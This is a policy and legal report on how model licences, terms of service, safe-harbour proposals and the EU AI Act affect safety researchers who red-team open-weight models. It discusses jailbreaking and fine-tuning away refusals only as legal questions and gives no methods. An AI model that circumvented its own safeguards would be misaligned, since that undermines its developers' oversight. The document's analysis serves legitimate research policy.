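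Whether a conduct rule covers red-teaming depends largely on its wording. If a clause forbids using a model for the purpose of fraud, a tester can argue that their purpose is to prevent fraud. That argument doesn't work if the clause forbids generating fraudulent content. Some licences also forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, which is a large part of what red-teamers do.

### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

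NVIDIA's Open Model License (2025) is permissive in most respects. Anyone may sell products built on the models, change the models and publish the results, and NVIDIA claims no ownership of outputs. But users lose all their rights under the licence if they bypass, disable or weaken a "Guardrail" in the model without a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

NVIDIA's term covers any technical limitation or safety guardrail "contained in the Model". Refusal training probably qualifies, since its effects are in the weights. If so, a successful jailbreak circumvents a guardrail, and fine-tuning a model to stop refusing disables one. An interpretability researcher who switches off part of a network to see whether it contributes to refusals may also be weakening a guardrail. NVIDIA makes no exception for testing or research.

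The user's rights end automatically, without warning or time to fix the problem, so a lab could lose its licence halfway through an experiment and not realise. The lab might argue that a secure test machine is itself an appropriate guardrail for that use, but it would be hard to call that "substantially similar" to a model that refuses harmful requests. NVIDIA was probably thinking of businesses, which may want to replace its safeguards with their own. The April 2025 version of the licence ended the user's rights after any bypass, even if the user added a replacement safeguard.

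VentureBeat describes the clause as a way to keep people from removing safety features for malicious use. The clause might influence a hosting provider with a legal department, but losing the licence is unlikely to deter a criminal who already has the weights.

NVIDIA has since moved away from the clause. The Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) published in April omits it and is irrevocable unless the user sues over patents or copyright. In May the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced that NVIDIA would use the foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future Nemotron language models. OpenMDW lets anyone "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" if they keep the licence text and notices when sharing the materials. It also ends if the user sues over patents or copyright, but it has no conduct rules or limits on outputs. Dolan (2026), in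 *For Approval*, submitted it to the Open Source Initiative in August and counted 19 NVIDIA models using it, along with models from Arcee AI and Poolside.

According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), OpenMDW applies to Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model in the family, and to the newer 3.5 models. The smaller Nemotron 3 Nano and Super remain under a separate Nemotron licence that NVIDIA (2025) wrote in December. However, VentureBeat reported at Super's launch that the model came under the October licence with the guardrail clause. Either VentureBeat mixed up two similar names or NVIDIA changed the terms.

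The repositories for Nano, Super and Ultra only link to licence terms on another website, where the text can change without leaving a record in the repository. A lab should therefore save a copy of the terms on the day it downloads the weights. It should also check which licence applies, since NVIDIA's similarly named Community Model License still forbids bypassing guardrails.

### Gemma's prohibited uses

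Google's Gemma models came with conduct rules from their launch in 2024 until Gemma 4. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) incorporates its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which bans, among other uses, generating malware or phishing content and giving instructions for making illegal substances. The policy also forbids attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters" or to intentionally make Gemma act against the policy, which comes close to a definition of red-teaming.

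Google's only exception for science covers sexually explicit content, which it allows for "scientific, educational, documentary, or artistic purposes". A court might therefore conclude that Google intended no exception for the other prohibited uses. That reading would bar researchers from testing whether Gemma will write a phishing email, even though they could have it write pornography for a study.

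Google reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise" when it reasonably believes that somebody has broken the terms. It could do this on its own services, but it has no obvious way to disable a file on a university's computer. For downloaded weights, termination is the more serious threat, because a user who breaks the terms may have to delete every copy of Gemma and every derivative model. Google's definition of a derivative includes models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly, so a lab could lose those as well as the model it tested.

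Anyone who shares Gemma or a derivative must also pass on the restrictions in an enforceable agreement. These restrictions now apply to Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, an NVIDIA tool that screens text and images for harmful material. NVIDIA made the tool by fine-tuning a small Gemma 3 model, so it lists the tool under both OpenMDW and Google's terms. The obvious way to test such a filter is to see what gets past it, but Google's policy seems to forbid that.

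Google dropped these rules for Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0 on April 2, 2026. The company promised in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers could build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

The old terms still apply to earlier Gemma models. They cover a great deal of material, since people had downloaded Gemma more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants by the time Gemma 4 came out. For Gemma 4, the rules depend on how a researcher gets access. When Dawid_M asked about using it through Google's API in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, the answer was that Google's service terms and prohibited-use policy applied.

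### Ai2's ImpACT licences

In 2023, Ai2, the non-profit institute behind the Olmo models, rated each model or dataset as low, medium or high risk and wrote a licence for each level. Ai2 says users may run and modify material at every level for their own purposes. They may share both the original and their derivatives if the material is low risk, only their derivatives if it is medium risk, and neither if it is high risk.

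The high-risk licence from Ai2 (2024) counts hosted access as sharing. A lab that fine-tuned a high-risk model could not publish the weights or let another lab query the model through an API.

Ai2's conduct rules restrict testers much less. They cover a short list of purposes, such as military weapons and predicting who will commit a crime, and do not mention harmful content in general or bypassing safeguards. Ai2 wrote no exemption for testing, but most red-teaming would not need one. Military topics are the main difficulty, because the rules forbid research related to military surveillance and apply to evaluating a model as well as using it. Ai2 gives users 30 days after written notice to fix a breach, and may publicly name those who break the conduct rules and do not fix the problem.

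Ai2 first used the licences for Dolma, the dataset on which it trained its early OLMo models. Researchers then found uses that Ai2 had not expected, such as predicting what data closed models had been trained on. In response to their feedback, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, which mainly requires attribution (Ai2, *Making a switch*, 2024). Ai2 released the OLMo models under Apache 2.0. At least one other Ai2 model on Hugging Face has the medium-risk licence.

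### One lab's tests under the three licences

A university lab might want to know how much a model would help a scammer. It could start with plain requests, then try jailbreaks, then train a copy that no longer refuses. Finally, it could train a safer version to give away.

| Step | NVIDIA Open Model License, October 2025 | Gemma terms before Gemma 4 | ImpACT high-risk licence |
|---|---|---|---|
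| Ask directly for phishing emails | Probably allowed, as it bypasses nothing | Forbidden if the model complies | Allowed |
| Try to jailbreak the model | Success may end the licence | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Train a private copy that doesn't refuse | Ends the licence unless a similar guardrail replaces the refusals | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Publish the phishing emails as evidence | No specific ban | The lab has already broken the terms by generating them | Probably allowed, with a label saying a machine wrote them |
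| Publish the weights of the safer version | Allowed, with a copy of the licence and a notice | Allowed, with Google's restrictions attached | Forbidden |

Of the three licences, Ai2's is the best for finding a problem but the worst for distributing a solution. None of the three exempts testing as such. Under Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW, the lab could take every step, though criminal law would still apply.

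### How common conduct clauses are

In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted the models on Hugging Face whose licences contain conduct clauses. Of about 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 had a licence. The paper reports conduct clauses on 12.1% of models and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. These percentages must refer to the licensed models, since 61.5% of the full set would be over a million, more than the number with any licence. Roughly 79,000 models therefore had conduct clauses.

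The paper describes adoption as growing, but it also cites an earlier study in which the share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. If both studies counted the same way, the share has since fallen. The number of models with conduct clauses could still have risen, because Hugging Face has grown so quickly.

McDuff's group also runs a free tool for writing such licences. In 14 months, people used it to make 308 of them, most often research-only versions. The tool puts ten clauses into every licence, so their presence doesn't reflect demand. The most popular of the fifteen optional clauses, a ban on intentionally deceiving people, appeared in only 25% of the licences.

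None of these 25 clauses forbids bypassing safeguards, so the NVIDIA and Google clauses that do go beyond the usual set. The malware ban covers only content meant to harm electronic systems, which gives a tester a good defence. Only the clause on medical advice explicitly exempts research, and it requires independent oversight. The same kind of exemption could be added to the other clauses.

The paper's main complaint is that developers have almost no way to find out whether users obey the licence terms. Software that scans code can detect a licensed component in a product, but not what people do with it. The paper calls tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking" and suggests places to report violations, hidden marks in a model's outputs, and fingerprints that identify a model. McDuff's group has an interest in making these licences work, but its complaint is hard to dispute for weights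 that run on private machines.

Better tracking could make matters worse for safety researchers, though. A hidden mark might show that a phishing email came from a particular model, but not whether a scammer or a tester requested it. Testers also publish their results, so they would be among the easiest users to catch. Developers should write research exemptions before they build tracking tools.

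### Rules for closed services

Researchers who use closed models face similar rules, which the company can enforce by closing their accounts. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching its safeguards. The paper concludes that the terms would prohibit independent work on breaking safeguards, even if the researcher called it red-teaming.

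OpenAI also forbade national security or intelligence uses without its "review and approval", and the study found no direct link for requesting that approval. It warns that a project with military or security funding might therefore be unable to use OpenAI's models, whatever its topic.

Davidson and colleagues read the companies' documents but did not interview researchers. Their study is good evidence of what the terms prohibit, but it doesn't show how often companies have punished testers or how many projects people have dropped. Testers could attract attention at Google, though. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, such as attempts to get around safety protections.

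The study proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research on sensitive topics under ethical oversight. This would suit universities, which already have ethics committees, but an independent researcher would need to find one.

### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

The better-known proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. The legal commitment was not to take legal action over public-interest research that followed established practice for disclosing security flaws, and the technical one was not to close researchers' accounts for doing that research.

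The proposal's most important condition is that companies should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that discretion at the time, so a researcher who embarrassed either company would have depended on its opinion of their motives.

In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in the policy paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening bans. They pointed out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. The US Justice Department had already said in 2022 it would stop bringing computer-crime charges over good-faith security research.

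Some protections have followed. In February 2025, IBM published a safe harbour policy, but it defined good-faith research as "accessing a computer" to test or investigate a security flaw (IBM, 2025). This covers someone who finds a way to steal data from an IBM chatbot, but may not cover someone who shows that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

HackerOne runs bug bounties, programmes in which businesses reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In January 2026 it launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026), which extends a 2022 framework for ordinary software, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop reports that the new framework is also meant for AI safety researchers who study unintended behaviour. But it is for other companies to adopt, and HackerOne cannot waive an AI developer's right to sue. OpenAI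 invites good-faith researchers to report vulnerabilities through its bug bounty, but this does not guarantee that it will leave their accounts open.

Neither IBM's policy nor HackerOne's framework seems to cover downloaded weights. Both grew out of security testing, where the main legal danger is a charge of breaking into someone else's computer. A researcher who runs Gemma 3 on a university machine isn't breaking into anything and has no account to lose, but risks breaching the licence and may then have no right to keep the model. IBM's own Granite models are open source with no conduct clauses, so their testers don't need a safe harbour against breach-of-licence claims.

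For models released as weights, the simplest protection would be a licence clause stating that good-faith testing does not break the conduct rules or end the user's rights, even when the tester shares results with other researchers. The NVIDIA, Gemma and ImpACT licences all lack such a clause. Google and NVIDIA have instead removed the conduct rules from the licences for their newer models, which protects testers more fully but also gives up any contractual claim against people who misuse the models.

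### Could bad actors claim the same protection?

The obvious objection to a safe harbour is that a criminal could ask a model for working malware, keep it, and claim to be doing research if the company noticed.

The usual reply is that protection depends on how people behave, not on what they call themselves. HackerOne, for example, excludes research done for extortion and tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If the two sides disagree about good faith, they should look to common practice in security research. The 2024 proposal similarly required testers to follow established disclosure practice. Someone who never reported the malware and used it on a victim would fail both tests. A company's promise also binds only that company, so the police could still act.

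This reply is fairly convincing about lawsuits, because a court can look at the evidence afterwards. It is weaker about account bans, because a company that must consider whether a user is a genuine researcher before banning them may give a criminal a few more days of access. Registering researchers in advance would reduce that risk, but it would bring back the problem of companies choosing their own critics.

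Disclosure rules also work poorly for open-weight models. A software company can fix a flaw before the researcher publishes it, but a model developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A licence exemption would therefore need its own rules about what testers may publish, particularly if they have made a version that no longer refuses harmful requests.

An exemption for downloaded weights would give criminals very little, because they already have the files and the developer cannot cut them off. It would mostly help researchers who would otherwise obey the licence and not run their tests.

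## The European Union's test for an open-source licence

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes lighter duties on developers that release a model under a "free and open-source licence". Licences that reserve commercial rights generally do not qualify, so developers that use them have to produce more documentation, most of which goes to regulators and business customers rather than safety researchers.

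### What the exemption covers

The duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts as putting the model on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

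The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four main duties. Article 54 adds another for companies based outside the EU.

| Duty | Who benefits directly | Open-source licence | Restricted licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Exempt | Required |
| Document the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it | Those companies | Exempt | Required |
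| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | The authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Copyright holders | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Everyone | Required | Required |

The European Commission explains that a model is fairly transparent if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. But an open licence reveals little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright still apply.

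The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so Meta would have to meet every obligation even if it released the model under Apache 2.0. The licence therefore matters mainly for small and medium-sized models.

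### The Commission's conditions

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that would disqualify it:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that apply above a certain number of users
- requirements to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses

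The developer must not make money from access to the model either. If academics use a model for free while businesses pay, the Commission counts that as monetisation. A research-only licence with a paid commercial version therefore fails the test both because it restricts use and because businesses pay for access. Optional paid support is acceptable if the model works without it.

Requiring personal data for access counts as charging, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. A model under Apache 2.0 could therefore fail the EU's test if people had to give their contact details to download it, as they did for Llama 2.

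Conduct clauses are harder to classify. The Commission says that a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and redistribution. But it also accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. A narrow ban on making malware might pass. As the last section showed, such a ban can also stop someone from testing whether a model will write malware, so a licence could count as open source in the EU and still hinder red-teamers.

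### The test applied

Meta's Muse Glimmer probably qualifies for the exemption. Apache 2.0 grants all four rights, and its conditions mostly concern notices and attribution. The model also seems small enough to avoid the systemic-risk category. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 55 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, by a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If Meta publishes the required information on architecture and use, it has to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary.

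MiniMax M2.7 fails the test because its licence forbids commercial use without written authorisation. MiniMax therefore has to write both sets of documentation and, as a Chinese company, needs a representative in the EU. These requirements would apply even if MiniMax granted every request for authorisation free of charge, because the licence itself restricts use.

The same reasoning gives fairly clear answers for most of the other licences:

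| Licence | Open source under the guidelines? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2's modified MIT | Probably | Its extra rule on displaying the model's name is a form of attribution |
| Gemma's terms before Gemma 4 | Doubtful | Some bans concern public safety, but others go further |
| Llama 2 Community License | No | Companies above 700 million users need a separate licence |
| Mistral's modified MIT for Medium 3.5 | No | Companies above a revenue threshold get no rights |
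| Kimi K3 licence | No | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement |
| Mistral Research License | No | It allows only non-profit personal or research use |

These results don't closely match what safety researchers may do. Kimi K3's licence and Mistral's Research License both fail, although the first lets a safety firm test, modify and sell the model freely and the second shuts the firm out. The Commission checks whether everyone has the same freedom, so a licence fails even if it restricts only a few cloud companies.

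The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, which it will use when it enforces the law. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Act itself requires a licence that allows use, modification and distribution, and it would be difficult to persuade a court that M2.7's licence gives businesses those rights.

### Why a research-only licence is not a research exclusion

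Article 2(6) separately excludes a model from the AI Act altogether if its developer made it specifically for scientific research and development and put it into service for that "sole purpose". A company might hope that a research-only licence qualifies its model for this exclusion.

A research-only licence doesn't qualify a model for the AI Act's scientific research exclusion, because the exclusion depends on why the developer made the model and how it supplies it, while the licence only controls what other people do with it. Cohere's Command A, for example, was both a research release and a model for enterprises, so it was not developed solely for science, even if everyone who downloads the weights is a scientist. Under Recital 25, which explains the exclusion, an AI system outside the exclusion remains subject to the Act even if people may use it for research (AI Act Explorer).

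The exclusion covers putting a model into service, which means supplying it directly to a user for first use or using it oneself. It does not mention placing a model on the market. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Position*, argue that it therefore protects in-house work and direct supply to a research partner, but not a public release. Major AI conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models, so a university team that does so might also lose the exclusion.

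The argument may overstate the danger to universities, although it follows the wording closely. A model reaches the market only if somebody supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university that posts weights for free may not be engaged in one. Wernick and Meding acknowledge that this phrase is unclear. Company funding or a planned spin-off would weaken the university's case, much as it would under Mistral's Research License.

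Most academic models are also too small to count as general-purpose. The Commission changed its size threshold after a public consultation, partly because the models on its list of examples that fell below 10²³ operations came from academic groups and research non-profits. The Act also largely excludes work done before a release, including work by companies, according to the Commission's *Scope and objectives* page.

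Researchers who only download a model do not become its provider. Those who modify a model and publish the result normally become providers only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If they cannot find out or estimate the original figure, they can use a third of 10²³ floating-point operations as the threshold, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

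A lab that fine-tuned all 230 billion parameters of M2.7 on 10 million tokens of refusals would use at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The lower of the two fallback figures is more than 2,000 times as large. For ordinary safety fine-tuning, the developer's licence is therefore a much greater obstacle than these parts of the AI Act.

### Who receives the extra documentation

The technical documentation could be very useful to a safety researcher because it covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, it also covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and acceptable use policies. A researcher can work out the architecture from M2.7's weights, but not which dangerous abilities MiniMax tested for or what it found.

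However, the developer has to give this documentation only to the AI Office and national authorities, and only when they ask. Those authorities must protect any trade secrets in it. University labs, non-profit institutes and independent researchers have no right to request it, and neither does the UK's AISI, which is not an EU authority.

The documentation on capabilities and limits is available more widely, but only to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. A safety firm would qualify if it were making a content filter with M2.7, but not if it were only auditing the model. A client that had built a chatbot on M2.7 could ask for the documentation and perhaps share it with the firm, subject to confidentiality.

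An exempt developer may tell outside researchers more than a restricted one does. To qualify for the exemption, it must publish information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. A restricted developer such as MiniMax can send similar information privately to its business customers. The published information may be much less detailed, but outside researchers, including doctoral students, can read it.

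The AI Office has opened three channels for outsiders to contact it, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Anyone can complain about suspected violations within the office's exclusive remit, companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and people who work with AI developers can report problems confidentially. A researcher who finds a training summary missing could try the first channel, but a complaint does not entitle them to see the technical documentation.

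A few researchers may get closer by working for the regulator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the AI Office appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it supervise certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The regulator, not the companies, would choose them. But the information they collect may be used only for the purposes of the Act, so they could not freely use it in a research paper.

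### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes, order a recall and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to every Llama model and the original Command A. M2.7 and Kimi K3 came out in 2026, so their providers get no extra time.

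The AI Office may struggle to check many licences. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small will probably concentrate on the most capable models, for which the open-source exemption is irrelevant. A medium-sized developer that wrongly claims the exemption could go unnoticed for some time unless a customer complains.

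The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but left the open-source exemption for general-purpose models unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the wording of the research exclusion is also unchanged. The main delays introduced by the law are for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, so they do not give model developers more time to meet the duties described here.

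### Did the exemption encourage companies to say "open source"?

In *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source* (April 2025), Willison examined a theory that Meta called Llama open source partly because of the AI Act. The Act favours open-source models but does not adopt the Open Source Initiative's definition or list approved licences, so a company could have hoped that regulators would accept a looser meaning. Willison, who is not a lawyer, found the theory credible.

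The evidence for it is circumstantial. Meta had something to gain, but there seems to be no public statement or internal document showing that the exemption influenced its choice of words. The timing doesn't fit well either, because Meta was already calling Llama 2 open source in July 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the Act. In an update to the post, Willison passes on an objection from Steve O'Grady, who traces Meta's loose use of the term to at least 2017 and a dispute over the licence for React, Meta's software for building websites.

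Meta also had less to gain than the theory suggests. The exemption would not have covered its largest Llama models, and for the smaller ones it would mainly have saved some paperwork. More plausibly, the Act gave Meta another reason to keep using a term it already liked.

Since July 2025, the "open source" label has had little legal value for a licence like Llama's. The Commission's guidelines give examples of disqualifying terms, including a requirement for additional licensing "if monthly active users exceed a certain number", which closely matches Meta's 700-million-user clause. Meta has since described Muse Spark Open as "open-weight", and Moonshot uses the same term for Kimi K3. The guidelines may have influenced this wording, but developers had been complaining about the misuse of "open source" for years.

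## What surveys of licences show, and whether the terms are followed

The licences described so far come with some of the best-known open-weight models, but most models on Hugging Face have no licence. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* reports that almost 70% of the roughly 2.9 million models the analyst firm scanned in early 2026 had none. Of the rest, more than two thirds had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, most often Apache 2.0.

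If copyright covers a model, only the owner may copy or change it by default, so a model with no licence is more restricted on paper than one under a non-commercial licence. Most people who uploaded these unlicensed models probably just left the licence field empty.

### How common non-commercial terms are

The most detailed count of non-commercial licences is a little older. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted 605,367 licensed models into categories and found non-commercial terms on 18,764 of them (3.1%), or about 1% of all the models they collected. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because they could not classify the licences of another 13.5%, and company-written licences are the hardest to classify. A further 19% had licences written for AI models, such as Llama and RAIL.

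A count of models gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as Kimi K3. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) instead weighted each licence by downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They hired people to label the 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week since June 2020. These models account for about half of all downloads.

| Survey | What it counts | No known licence | Non-commercial |
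|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | About 2.9 million models | Almost 70% | Not given separately |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 605,367 licensed models | Left out | 3.1% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of the most popular models in 2025 | 31.2% | Not given separately, probably about 1% at most |

Models under open-use licences made up 55.1% of downloads in 2025, those with an acceptable-use policy 9.7% and those requiring attribution 3.0%. Together with undocumented models, these account for 99% of downloads, which suggests that non-commercial licences cover at most about 1%, unless the categories overlap. Longpre and colleagues say that non-commercial and attribution terms are becoming more common, but from a low base. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, since automated software fetches some small models repeatedly and a company may download a model once and use it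 for years.

Neither method shows which licences cover the most capable models. A project with the Open Source Initiative found that large AI developers generally released their flagship open models under their own restrictive licences and their smaller or older models under standard open-source licences. Meta did the same in 2026 with Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer. Restrictive licences will therefore often affect researchers who want the strongest available weights, but may never affect those who study small models.

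### Three audits of what happens to the terms

Jewitt and colleagues also looked for licence drift, where what people build from a model has a different licence from the model itself. They collected data on 1.6 million models, then picked about 9,000 popular ones and searched GitHub for Python programs that mention them. They used software to check that each program loads the model and does not just name it in a comment, which left about 140,000 projects. They then compared each project's licence with the model's, using a table of which licences are compatible.

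By this test, 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a project (35.5%) broke the model's terms. Usually the project had a permissive licence such as MIT and the model did not. The AI-specific licences, which often require developers to pass on their terms, were involved in 85% of the violations. Links between a permissively licensed project and a non-commercial model made up about 10% of the violations and 3.5% of all links.

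The headline figure depends heavily on the choice of compatibility table. The rate falls to 3.2% with a table from the European Commission's licensing tool and to 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues correctly argue that these tables miss the special duties in AI licences, but their method seems to overcount violations. A program that downloads a model when somebody runs it does not contain the weights, and its MIT licence covers only the code. A university lab that studied a non-commercial model and published its analysis code under MIT would count as a violator, although it had done nothing the model's licence forbids.

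The audit covers only public Python code, so it cannot detect companies using non-commercial models in private products, the use that developers most want to prevent.

Uploaders on Hugging Face can name the model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used this information to build family trees from 1.86 million models. They could compare the licences of a parent and its derivative in 320,065 cases, and the licence had changed in about 48,000 of them (15%).

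Most of the changes were to looser terms. Gemma's licence changed most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Google's conduct rules. Derivatives of models under CC BY-NC also tended to be released under MIT, which allows commercial use. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the pressure towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal enforcement. They may be right, but many of these uploaders may never have read the original licence, in which case they were not weighing openness against legal risk.

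A model family tree depends on the information that people enter. Fewer than a third of models have a parent listed, and anyone who deliberately hides a model's origin will not appear in the data. On the other hand, a change of licence is not always a breach, because the uploader may have had permission or may have replaced a permissive licence with a stricter one, which is often allowed.

The third audit found problems even where developers had chosen permissive licences. MIT and Apache 2.0 both require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences and found that 95.8% did not include the text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications it also checked. Of the applications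 that used a model with both, only 5.75% kept the model's copyright notice.

Large organisations did no better, with only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent ones having the right documents. The 2026 audit presents this as a serious legal risk because the missing text contains the permission and its conditions. The risk seems small when the developer chose the licence label, since a court would be unlikely to punish someone for believing it. The risk is greater when someone else chose the label, but an audit that looks for files cannot distinguish these cases. The audit also covered only models with traceable training data, and just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list any training data.

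The measured rate of non-compliance therefore depends on what counts as a conflict. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found at least one conflict in 52% of the supply chains they examined, but they counted missing licences and small differences between MIT and Apache 2.0 as conflicts. They reported 60 conflicts to the projects involved, and developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by publication. All four studies found that people often drop or ignore licence terms, but none gives a reliable rate for non-commercial terms.

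### From a non-commercial model to an MIT label

Suppose a company releases a language model under CC BY-NC. A student fine-tunes it to refuse dangerous requests and uploads the new weights. The student names the original model correctly but picks MIT from the list of licences. A safety firm finds the student's version, sees the MIT label and sells it to a bank.

If copyright protects the weights, the firm has no right to sell them. The student could license only their own contribution, such as the training examples. As RedMonk puts it, "you may not convey rights you yourself do not have". The company never allowed commercial use, and the student's label does not change that. The firm may still study the model, modify it and share it for non-commercial purposes, since the company offered those rights to everyone.

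The firm's honest mistake would not normally defeat a copyright claim, though it might reduce the damages. The firm also could not easily recover any damages it paid from the student, because the MIT licence provides the work "as is" and specifically disclaims any promise that it does not infringe someone else's rights.

Jewitt and colleagues estimate that a better choice of licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they found between models and applications, but a new label cannot remove a non-commercial condition on the original model. Even if the firm changes the label back, it has to get the company's permission or start from a different model.

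If the student had uploaded only a LoRA adapter and not the full weights, the MIT label might be correct for the adapter. But the adapter does nothing without the original model, so the firm would still need a commercial licence for that model.

In *Current Model Licensing Practices Are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) blame the lack of standard model licences for legal problems in real repositories and propose a new set of licences. Standard licences would make it easier for a student to choose one, but they wouldn't help a firm detect a wrong choice.

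### Does the developer own the weights?

All of this depends on the company owning a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful. An ordinary software licence works because copying the software without permission would be illegal. The licence gives permission on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them can lose that permission. If the law does not protect the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them.

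Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that American copyright law probably does not protect model weights, partly because copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an image generator to giving an artist instructions, which does not make someone the author. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training.

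Their other reason is that copyright does not cover procedures, systems or methods of operation. People use weights for what they make a computer do, not for their expression.

There are several possible replies:

- **Compiled software.** Copyright protects programs in the form of ones and zeros, which people cannot read either. But a compiler produces those from code that a human wrote, and weights have no such original.
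- **The training data.** A creative selection of material can have its own copyright, and a developer might argue that the weights embody its selection. However, developers gather much of their data automatically and do not own it. The argument would also help the authors who are suing AI companies, since it implies that models contain the works they were trained on.
- **The code that runs the model.** This probably is protected, but users can usually run the weights with somebody else's software.

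Henderson and Lemley seem to have the stronger argument under current American law, particularly for models trained on data scraped from the web. A developer that wrote or carefully chose much of its training data would have a better claim to copyright in the weights. No court has settled the question, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* noted in August 2026. That paper also considers weights unlikely to qualify for copyright.

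Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract law. A person who clicks "I agree" before downloading a model has probably made a contract, but it binds only the people who made it. The safety firm in the example never dealt with the company. Neither did anyone who downloaded a copy of FLUX.2 [dev] that Unsloth had reposted without the original access gate. If the weights have no copyright, the company could perhaps sue the student for breaking the agreement, but it would have little legal recourse against the firm.

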